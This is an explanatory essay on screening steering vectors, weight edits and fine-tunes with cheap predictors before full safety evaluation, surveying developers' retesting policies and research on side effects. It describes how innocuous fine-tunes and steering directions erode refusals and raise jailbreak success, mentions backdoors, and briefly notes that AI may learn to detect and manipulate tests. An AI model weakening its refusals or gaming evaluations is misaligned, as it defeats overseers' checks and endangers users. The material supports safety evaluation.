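# Multi-fidelity screening: using cheap predictors to decide which model interventions need full safety evaluation

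## Why some model changes are screened before they are tested

Multi-fidelity screening is a way to sort many candidates when the most accurate test takes too many resources to run on all of them. Every candidate first gets a rough test that takes fewer resources, and only some go on to the accurate one. Chemists use this method to look for new drugs, and health services use it to look for cancer. Here the candidates are changes to language models, and the accurate test is a safety evaluation, which measures how often a changed model does things its developer wanted it to refuse.

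Most organisations that use a language model modify it. They make it answer in a fixed format, correct a fact, or train it on their own documents, and they may produce dozens of versions before they get one they like. An *intervention* is any such deliberate change to a trained model's behaviour. The interventions considered here are steering vectors, weight edits and fine-tunes.

### Three ways to change a model

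While a language model runs, each of its layers holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it is processing. These numbers are the model's activations. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which the developer adds to the activations at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction to add, and α sets the strength. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built such a vector to make models answer in JSON, a machine-readable data format. They recorded activations for a set of requests with and without an added instruction to use JSON, and took the average difference as v. For this vector, they recomputed α at each token to bring the activation up to a target value along v. The share of valid JSON from Llama-2-7B-Chat,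 a small open model from Meta, rose from 61 to 74 percent.

A *weight edit* changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next. A common example, repeated in *Steer2Edit* (2026), is changing the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from Paris to London. ROME, a well-known editing method, first finds the layers on which the answer depends. It injects noise into the model, then restores the intermediate states one at a time to find those that bring the answer back. As *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) explains, it then adds a rank-one term to a single weight matrix. A rank-one term is the product of one column of numbers, a, and one row, bᵀ, so the edited matrix is W' = W + abᵀ. For an input x, the edited layer returns Wx + a(bᵀx). The edit adds the direction a in proportion to how well the input matches b, which makes it something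 like a conditional steering vector.

A *fine-tune* is a further round of training on new examples. A firm that wants summaries of its staff's chats might train a model on SAMSum, a public collection of about 16,000 messenger-style conversations with their summaries. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it produces a second complete model to store. A *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to some of the matrices, W' = W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-32 correction, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Adapters therefore take few resources to train and store, and one base model can serve many of them.

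### What the expensive test involves

A *full evaluation* is the behavioural safety test whose result counts as the reference answer. Even a simple one can take a lot of work. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave each model all 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that spans 44 categories from insults to terrorism. A second language model, the *judge*, then marked whether each answer gave substantial help with the request. People had labelled 2,640 answers to train the judge, and its agreement with human annotators was 81 percent on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

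One evaluation run can't settle whether an intervention is harmful. At ordinary settings a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Training is also partly random. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled after four passes through the data ranged from 73 to 82 percent. If a team counts an intervention as harmful when it raises that share by more than five percentage points, a nine-point spread could put two runs of the same recipe on opposite sides of the line. Any quick screen is subject to the same uncertainty, because the team can check it only against the full evaluation.

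Direct requests are also the mildest attacks in a thorough test. Attackers rephrase refused requests, so evaluators run programs that repeatedly rewrite a request until the model complies. Each attempt takes several exchanges with the model. Xiong and colleagues ran one such attack on 400 requests and two others on only 50. Human testers may then probe the model or read a sample of answers to check the judge.

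The number of answers to generate is the number of variants multiplied by the numbers of strengths, behaviours or attack conditions, prompts, and repeated samples per prompt. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested each vector at six nonzero strengths and put the harmful requests in three ways, once plainly and twice with a simple attack. A team that used this grid for 50 vectors, with 100 prompts and five samples of each answer, would have to generate and judge 450,000 answers. Testing for truthfulness or for needless refusals of innocent requests would require more.

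Published figures for the resources that evaluations use come mostly from capability tests, so they give only the order of magnitude for safety tests. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports 7,445 hours of GPU time for 192,000 answers to mathematics problems, though those answers averaged some 15,000 tokens and answers in a safety test are usually much shorter. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that using a judge model adds about 60 percent more tokens. Tests in which a model operates a computer cost far more. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) mentions up to thousands of US dollars for a single run of one model, and suggests this is probably why the makers of an earlier benchmark ran each model only once. Evaluators therefore already economise by running fewer repeats, whereas screening would reduce the number of model changes that need a full test.

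### Harmless aims, harmful results

Screening matters largely because developers can't tell from an intervention's purpose whether it is dangerous. The evidence for fine-tuning begins with Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction-and-answer datasets, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average than the originals.

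Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, none of them harmful. The rate of unsafe answers to a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. When they instead trained a LoRA adapter on the same number of examples, the rate was 2.4 percent, slightly better than the original model's. With 5,000 examples, the adapter's rate was 44.8 percent. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training an adapter on 5,000 examples raised the rate only from 7.3 to 9.1 percent. A rule based on the type of intervention, or on the amount of training data, would have got some of these cases wrong.

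Fine-tuning a model to summarise, as in the earlier example, can also make it less safe. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) did their own safety training on a Llama-2-7B model, then fine-tuned it on the summarisation dataset SAMSum. Its harmfulness score rose from 3.3 to 29.7 percent.

Even an edit meant to make a model safer can increase its harmful responses. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) studied models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model produce an attacker's chosen response. They found the direction in the activations that the trigger excites and removed it from the weights. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, this nearly eliminated one kind of backdoor but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because the direction overlapped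 with those the model uses to refuse. A version of the edit that protected four refusal directions limited the rise to just under six points. Steering can also increase harmful responses. For example, the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful compliance from 0 to 11.5 percent without any attack.

These results show that innocent changes sometimes cause harm, and that the harm can be large. They don't show how often this happens among the interventions a working team produces, because researchers chose these settings to study the harm. The results are still encouraging for screening, which is useful only if some interventions do harm and others don't. Some of the vectors that Li and colleagues tested made attacks less likely to succeed.

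### Predictors, fidelity and cascades

The tests that need the least compute do not run the changed model. They use a *static predictor*, a score computed from the weights, the steering direction, the training data or the unmodified model. One example is the angle between a new steering vector and the direction associated with refusal, and another might be the share of training examples written as lists. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) considers whether a developer with only the original model can predict how a vector will affect other behaviours.

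How far to trust such a score depends on its *fidelity*, which is how closely it tracks the result of the full evaluation. A test that takes a lot of computation can still have low fidelity. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a cautiously tuned LoRA. The model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, stayed the same to four decimal places. Anand also measured how strongly the model preferred its own remembered answer to one in a document it was given, and the spread of that preference across unedited facts shrank by 36 percent. MMLU runs the edited model on thousands of questions, yet it had no fidelity for this kind of damage. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand ran, MMLU fell to the level of guessing while the usual checks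 on the edits themselves showed no problem. Fidelity therefore depends on the harm being tested for, so a team has to decide which harms its full evaluation covers before it can say how good a substitute is.

A *screening cascade* is a sequence of tests, usually starting with the one that needs the fewest resources, in which a candidate's result on each test determines whether it goes on to the next. A team might score every new adapter from its training data, run the suspicious ones on 50 harmful prompts, and fully evaluate only those that do badly on the prompts. Interventions that go on to the full evaluation are *flagged*. The team releases the rest, which are *unflagged*, without a full evaluation.

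### Counting the mistakes

An intervention is *harmful* if the full evaluation would show that it worsens safety by more than a stated margin. In a hypothetical example, a team screens 200 interventions and flags 30 of them. An outside funder then pays for full evaluations of all 200, so the team knows which ones are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 24 | 30 |
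| Unflagged | 4 | 166 | 170 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Ten of the 200 interventions are harmful, so the *base rate* is 5 percent. The screen flagged six of those ten, so its *sensitivity* is 60 percent. The other four are *false negatives*, or misses, so the *miss rate* is 40 percent. Sensitivity and the miss rate both come from the first column. The *false omission rate* comes from the second row, where four of the 170 interventions that the team releases are harmful, or 2.4 percent.

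The screen let through four of every ten harmful changes, even though 97.6 percent of the changes it released were harmless. A manager who heard only the second figure would probably be content. The two figures differ so much because harmful changes were scarce. A screen that flagged nothing would have a false omission rate of only 5 percent here, while its miss rate would be 100 percent.

The algebra is short. Write π for the base rate, m for the miss rate, and s for the share of harmless interventions that the screen leaves unflagged (166 of 190 here, or 87 percent). Then

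false omission rate = πm / (πm + (1 − π)s)

The false omission rate, which is the share of candidates passed by the screen that are harmful, depends on how many candidates were harmful to begin with. For the same screen, with a miss rate m of 40 percent, it is 31 percent if half the candidates are harmful and 0.2 percent if one in 200 is. A developer who reports a low false omission rate without the base rate therefore gives almost no information about how well the screen catches harm, although the figure does describe the risk in an average release.

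Most predictors return a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which the screen flags a case. Two common measures describe the score without using a cut-off. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Spearman's *rank correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two orderings agree, such as cases ordered by predicted harm and by measured harm. Neither measure gives the miss rate at a particular cut-off. A predictor that ranks most cases well can still give a few of the most harmful ones low scores.

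The outsider's help is the least realistic part of the example. In practice, a team fully evaluates the interventions it flagged, so it learns the first row. It learns nothing about the second row, including the four misses, unless it takes an *audit sample*, which means fully evaluating some unflagged interventions chosen at random.

### Unequal errors

The 24 false alarms in the table lead to 24 unnecessary full evaluations, a known amount of extra work that the team does once. Each of the four misses releases a harmful change to users. Nobody knows in advance how much harm it will do, and the problem may not come to light until someone exploits it. A screen with many false alarms can therefore be a good one. Suppose the team lowers its cut-off, flags 40 more interventions, and catches three of the four harmful changes it had missed. It now has 61 false alarms and one miss, sensitivity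 is 90 percent, and it still runs 70 full evaluations instead of 200. If the team lowered the cut-off until the screen flagged everything, there would be no misses, but it would have to run all 200 evaluations.

Much of what such a cascade needs already exists. Researchers have built static predictors for steering vectors and for fine-tuning data, and have measured how well some of them work. Benchmarks and judge models are in routine use. Statisticians and engineers have worked out the mathematics for sequential tests and for searches that combine quick, rough measurements with slower, more accurate ones, and medical screening programmes have long experience of keeping misses down. But no published system appears to combine these parts to decide which model interventions get a full safety evaluation. Experience in other fields suggests that a cascade would avoid most of the testing work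 and miss few harmful changes, but nobody has measured its miss rate on the mix of vectors, edits and adapters that a real team would screen. Xiong and colleagues advise testing the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, the layer or the strength changes. A cascade would depart from that advice by skipping the full test for interventions it doesn't flag.

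## How developers decide today which model changes get a full evaluation

The largest AI developers have written rules about when a changed model needs thorough testing again. They were concerned about catastrophes, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, so the rules mostly cover *capability*, meaning what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. But the harmful interventions described so far mostly changed a model's willingness to answer harmful requests. For example, a Llama model that starts answering such requests after fine-tuning on 100 innocent examples has probably learned nothing new about weapons or fraud.

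Under these rules, a large enough change to the model, a scheduled date, or a worrying result on a less resource-intensive test can trigger a new assessment. Most developers use some combination of these triggers.

### Tests that lead to more tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe risks, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" level of capability, at which a model needs strong safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it needs them even during development.

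OpenAI uses two kinds of test to find out whether a model has reached one of these levels. *Scalable Evaluations* are automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous ability, such as whether the model can troubleshoot the laboratory steps in making a pathogen. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score at which the model may have reached the level. *Deep Dives* are slower and gather evidence on whether the automated results are right. Experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, or an outside group may run a study in a biology laboratory.

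OpenAI runs the full set of Scalable Evaluations on every model its policy covers before release. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a Deep Dive. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can also conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The process is therefore a screening cascade, in which a model with low scores can be released without any expert study. OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall (sensitivity), but it sets no figure.

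OpenAI has since added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, even though a high score on them doesn't prove that the model has it. But a low score rules out a capability only if the test rarely fails to detect it.

This sequence worked in August 2026, when a few days of internal evaluations showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity by Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on these results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and said that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model. However, OpenAI would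 have tested a big new model like Astra closely under any rule. Screening is harder for small updates that nobody expects to matter.

Google DeepMind has the most layered procedure for model changes. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full "critical capability assessment" before its first external release. For later versions, staff do a lighter check on various saved copies of the model at the end of a round of post-training (any training after the main run, including fine-tuning). They look at where the version came from, its size, its input types, and its scores on general benchmarks, and may then run reduced versions of the danger tests. The version gets a new full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and the company believes that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

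This comes closest, of the rules in force, to a screening cascade for model changes. It uses origin and size as crude static predictors. General benchmarks are less reliable, and a check that relied on MMLU would have passed Anand's damaged model. Google DeepMind does leave some margin by setting "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach that level between two full assessments.

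Developers also use cascades to monitor conversations. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes plans from October 2024 for a small model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. A cascade suits this task because there are millions of conversations and each takes seconds to check. Developers release far fewer models, which may be why their rules for models still rely on case-by-case judgement.

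### Rules based on the size of the change

The scope of OpenAI's policy matters as much as its tests, because a Scalable Evaluation can catch only the models it is run on. The policy covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially extend what AI can do. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if their capability has risen unexpectedly. According to a footnote, if a model is below the High level, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from it will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think capability has risen significantly.

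This rule is somewhat circular because it requires a test only after OpenAI notices an unexpected rise, which it may not notice without a test. In the newer document, OpenAI partly addresses this with "lighter-touch" evaluations at moments such as the release of an updated model, though it says only that it may run them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, goes further with a sample framework in which the developer defines specific trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations.

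Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) formerly required comprehensive testing for any model "notably more capable" than the last one tested that way. One way to qualify was a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which meant that the model's performance on relevant automated tests had to improve as much as it would have with four times the training computation. The officer in charge of the policy could also order comprehensive testing for smaller improvements. Otherwise, the policy required "no further testing".

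Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't define that phrase with a numerical multiple, which makes the standard more flexible but harder for outsiders to check.

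The European Union has a compute threshold that determines who is legally responsible for a modified model, and only indirectly who must test it. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning falls below this threshold, and presents that as a way to spare developers from excessive regulation. Even above the threshold, the company's duties cover only the modification, and safety evaluations are compulsory only for the most advanced models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but it bases its enforcement on them and can impose fines from August 2026.

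Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, seen three times each, takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, so the threshold for a modifier normally starts at about 3.3 × 10²². That is more than 400,000 times what this fine-tune uses.

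The line doesn't apply to the original developer. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a provider's own later fine-tuning is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's existing duties continue, but the fine-tuning doesn't trigger a new set.

Providers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice. Its safety and security chapter, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), normally requires evaluation by independent outsiders, but a provider can skip this for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison rests on benchmark performance and other characteristics such as architecture. A fine-tuned copy has the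 same architecture as its parent and may score almost the same on most benchmarks. By those criteria, it could count as similarly safe even if it no longer refuses many harmful requests, unless the benchmarks include such requests.

### Rules based on the calendar

A rule applied to each change separately can miss the combined effect of many small changes. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore also required comprehensive testing once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of those improvements.

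Anthropic originally set the interval between evaluations at three months. It once finished a round three days late and explained in its published review that the delay had let its teams get better at drawing out what the model could do. It lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models, and it expects to analyse similar models together.

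For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety report that European rules require, but it has more grounds for skipping the update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

A calendar rule has a big advantage for screening because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about which changes are dangerous, but it delays testing. If a team releases changes at a steady rate and tests everything once every six months, a harmful change will have been in use for three months on average before the test.

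### What one release retested

The rules leave a lot to judgement, so it helps to look at what developers do in practice. Developers publish a *system card* with a major release to report how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three related models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is less expensive; and Luna, the fastest and least expensive.

OpenAI ran its standard tests on Sol, Terra and Luna instead of assuming that the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, would behave like Sol. The tests included difficult requests for disallowed content, harmful requests with images, and tasks in which a model might overwrite a user's data. On the disallowed-content tests, the three models mostly scored within a few points of each other, and the smaller ones sometimes did slightly better. But on requests for gory content, 71 percent of Sol's answers were acceptable, 60 percent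 of Terra's and 59 percent of Luna's. For avoiding overwrites, Sol scored 0.83 and Luna scored 0.73. Using Sol's results to predict Luna's would have been about right in most categories, but clearly too optimistic for gory content and overwrites.

OpenAI applied a newer method, deployment simulation, only to Sol when forecasting disallowed content. It took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had Sol write a new version of the last answer in each. An automated labeller then counted the answers that broke the rules. OpenAI forecast about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5, but a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05 to 0.07 percent. It also measured the method's fidelity directly by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's actual behaviour. The simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI couldn't check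 the forecasts it had made before GPT-5.5's release, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. It released Terra and Luna with no such forecast in the card.

The most demanding work was testing the safeguards around the models. OpenAI's automated search for ways past them used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip, which is too much to repeat for every adapter.

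OpenAI notes in the card that it keeps changing its models after launch, and that the scores it gives for older models come from recent versions and may differ from those it originally published. OpenAI evidently retests some updates too small to get a card of their own, but outsiders see the results only when the next big release appears.

### A small steering vector and a thousand examples

In an afternoon, a product team might add the JSON steering vector from Xiong and colleagues' experiments or fine-tune a model on 1,000 harmless examples. The fine-tune could do a lot of damage or none.

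No rule based on size would cover either the vector or the fine-tune. The vector involves no training, the fine-tune is hundreds of thousands of times below the European threshold, and neither makes a model significantly more capable. Anthropic's Risk Reports would eventually cover them if Anthropic itself released the changed model, though probably grouped with related models. If a customer made the change, the developers' rules would hardly apply. OpenAI treats the decision to offer fine-tuning as a change worth assessing, so it assesses the service as a whole rather than each customer's job.

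A rule based on test results could catch both changes, but only if the test measures how readily the model agrees to harmful requests. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could extract. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic likewise tested models without their safety training. A change that only weakens refusals can't raise scores on these tests, because the refusals are already gone. The disallowed-content tests in the GPT-5.6 card instead measure what the released model agrees to do. They would very likely expose damage as large as Guo and colleagues found after full fine-tuning, and a few hundred prompts should be enough to show the JSON vector's effect as well. But none of these rules clearly requires a team to run such tests on every small change.

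Developers could reasonably defend this arrangement while models were weak. If a model that never refuses still can't help a novice make a weapon, then a variant with weakened refusals can't either, so a single assessment covers thousands of small changes. But OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so their safety now depends on safeguards, including trained refusals. Sol and Terra also have classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes, and a steering vector changes those activations. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether steering disturbs such classifiers. OpenAI's footnote exempting fine-tuned versions applies only when the parent model is below High, so as worded it doesn't exempt fine-tunes of GPT-5.6. The defence also never covered lesser harms, such as help with fraud, or the broader misbehaviour that training on some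 small datasets causes.

### Frequent releases and the case against automated tests

OpenAI relies on automated tests because they are fast. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and that testing has to keep up. Experts still do Deep Dives to make sure that the automated tests measure the right things. Anthropic faced the same pressure but chose to test less often so that it could test better. That approach is little use to a team with 200 adapters, which can't give each one six months of careful attention.

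The objection is that automated tests can miss things, and that the developer alone decides whether to look further. Developers largely concede that tests can miss things. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a frontier model's capability as a lower bound, since better techniques may later draw out more. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. In its current policy, Anthropic gives one reason it can't offer guarantees about misaligned systems, which is that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

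Outside critics have concentrated on the second half. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the policy better structured than the old one but a weak commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Another, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the changes but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little external accountability. These criticisms matter for automated testing, though neither is aimed at it, because a low automated score ends the inquiry unless somebody inside the company wants to continue.

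OpenAI has promised periodic Deep Dives. If it ran some of them on randomly chosen models that had scored low on the automated tests, it could use the results as an audit sample to estimate how often those tests miss. OpenAI hasn't committed to choosing models this way, and even if it did, it would take a long time to learn much from only a few major releases a year. A team that screens hundreds of adapters has far more cases to sample from and could measure its own miss rate sooner.

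## Predicting the side effects of steering vectors

A steering vector is the easiest intervention to inspect before use, because a team can compare it with other directions in the model without generating any answers. No developer's rule would clearly have required a safety test of the JSON vector, but a team might have run one anyway if it had seen a warning sign in the vector's geometry.

### How much else a vector changes

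In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues measured thousands of side effects, whereas most studies of steering check a handful. They listed 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies, securing code against attack and refusing borderline requests, and built a steering vector for each. They then steered three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

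Ong and colleagues tested each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples at each strength. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to each behaviour's scores against steering strength. The average slope over the prompts, Mᵢⱼ, measures how much steering behaviour i changes behaviour j, and these averages form a *cross-effect matrix*. Each row shows one vector's effects on all the behaviours, and each column shows every vector's effect on one behaviour, such as refusal.

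Building the matrix took about 128,000 steered answers per model. Generating and judging them took 30 to 35 GPU-hours for each of six sets of prompts, or about three GPU-hours per vector. A team with ten vectors and a small model might as well measure everything. Forecasting makes more sense for a large model, or when the full evaluation includes attacks and human testers.

Side effects were common. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The median significant effect was a fifth to a quarter of a point on the judge's scale, over the range of strengths that kept the text coherent. Some effects were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, a vector for clear policy explanations also raised the model's initiative (volunteering suggestions) by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, random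 directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

About 64 percent of the variation in the matrix follows a single pattern, in which a vector makes answers either more elaborate or more terse. Safety behaviours followed this pattern to a large extent only on Qwen2.5-7B. On the two Gemma models, most of the change in safety behaviours was unrelated to elaboration, which makes it harder to forecast.

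The matrix is a limited measure of safety. Its prompts include borderline requests but no *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The scores also depend on the judge. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers almost identically. But when a human rater scored 15 of the behaviours, agreement reached the level Ong and colleagues had set in advance on only four, including detecting harmful intent.

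### Checking the angle to refusal

The usual quick check on a vector is the cosine of the angle between it and another direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To screen for lost refusals, a team first estimates the *refusal direction*, typically by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. A vector with a strongly negative cosine to that direction should weaken refusals, and one with a cosine near zero should have little effect on them.

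Cosine can't describe the whole matrix of side effects, because cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u) and side effects aren't symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Any rule based only on cosine, or on another symmetric measure of similarity, predicts the same sign for both effects, so it gets one of them wrong. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. On behaviours left out of the fitting, plain cosine explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 percent.

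A screen for refusal needs only one column of the matrix, though, and never has to predict the reverse effect, so cosine could fail on the matrix as a whole and still rank vectors well for refusal. If it did, vectors that point along the refusal direction would raise refusals, and cosine would have a clear positive correlation with the measured effect. Ong and colleagues found correlations of −0.09, −0.10 and −0.02. These estimates are imprecise, with about 50 vectors per model, but when they repeated the analysis with confidence intervals, the upper ends reached only 0.06 to 0.19.

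Li and colleagues found almost the opposite. For nine vectors on each of six models, they compared the vector's cosine to the refusal direction with how fast attacks became more successful as the steering strength rose. Under one simple attack, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the models, so vectors pointing away from refusal made the attack work more often. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no relationship. With plain harmful requests, the correlation was strong on all six models, from −0.78 to −0.96.

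Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. But Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused across prompts that were mostly ordinary. They also steered at different depths, one group at layer 19 of 28 and the other at layer 13. The nine vectors fell into two clusters, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it. With so few points, two clusters are enough to produce a very high correlation, and nobody checked whether the fitted line would predict a tenth vector.

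Even in that experiment, overlap with refusal was only part of the cause. When Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from each vector, so that its cosine with the refusal direction was zero, the vector's effect on attack success typically shrank by only 15 to 25 percent. They suggest that a single direction doesn't capture all of refusal, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

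Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 random directions and gave it 100 harmful requests. The model complied with none without steering and 4.6 percent of the time with it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any fixed direction, so a cosine check would pass almost all of these vectors. The researchers also tried 1,000 directions that represent recognisable concepts. Of these, 817 got the model to answer at least one harmful request, and a direction for modal verbs got it to answer 35. The harmful concept directions they compared with the refusal direction had cosines near zero with it.

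Steering strength probably accounts for some of the harm. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors half to three-quarters as long as a typical activation, while Ong and colleagues used at most about 6 percent of that length on Gemma-3-4B to keep the text coherent. Cosine similarity ignores strength, so a team that relies on it would give a vector the same score at every strength.

Goyal and Daumé give an even more direct counterexample in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They tested vectors meant to stop models from refusing innocent requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. One of their methods makes the vector perpendicular to the refusal direction before using it. This method barely changed how safely four models answered direct harmful requests, but under jailbreak prompts their safety scores fell by 0.09 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

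It is therefore sensible to flag a vector with a strongly negative cosine, but a cosine near zero doesn't justify releasing one. A different comparison direction may work better. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes an optimisation method that finds a single component of a steering vector responsible for the damage. Removing that component restored safety with little loss of the intended effect, including against types of attack that the search hadn't used. If this result holds, the harm lies along one direction, and the ordinary refusal direction is a poor estimate of it.

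### A forecast from the unsteered model

Ong and colleagues built a better static predictor by estimating what happens to a vector after it enters the model. They needed only unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. For each answer, they recorded the activations at the layer where steering would be applied and again four or five layers later, and had the judge score all 67 behaviours. Measuring one vector directly takes about as many answers, so the predictor saves work from the second vector onward.

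They first fitted a *probe* for each behaviour, a linear formula that estimates the judge's score s from the later activation g:

sⱼ ≈ rⱼ · g + constant

If something shifts the later activation by δ, the estimated score changes by rⱼ · δ. Next they fitted a matrix W, the *propagation map*, which estimates the later activation from the earlier one:

g ≈ Wh + constant

They fitted W by ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large entries so that the matrix doesn't fit noise. Steering changes the earlier activation from h to h + αvᵢ. The estimated later activation then shifts by αWvᵢ, and the probe turns that shift into a change in score:

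predicted change in behaviour j = α⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The formula can give opposite signs for behaviour A's effect on B and B's effect on A because it represents each behaviour twice, with v for causing it and r for detecting it. For example, in a model with two-dimensional activations where W changes nothing, v could be (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and r could be (1, −1) for A and (1, 1) for B. Each steering vector then raises its own behaviour by one point, but steering A also raises B by one point, while steering B lowers A by one. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest that they don't interact.

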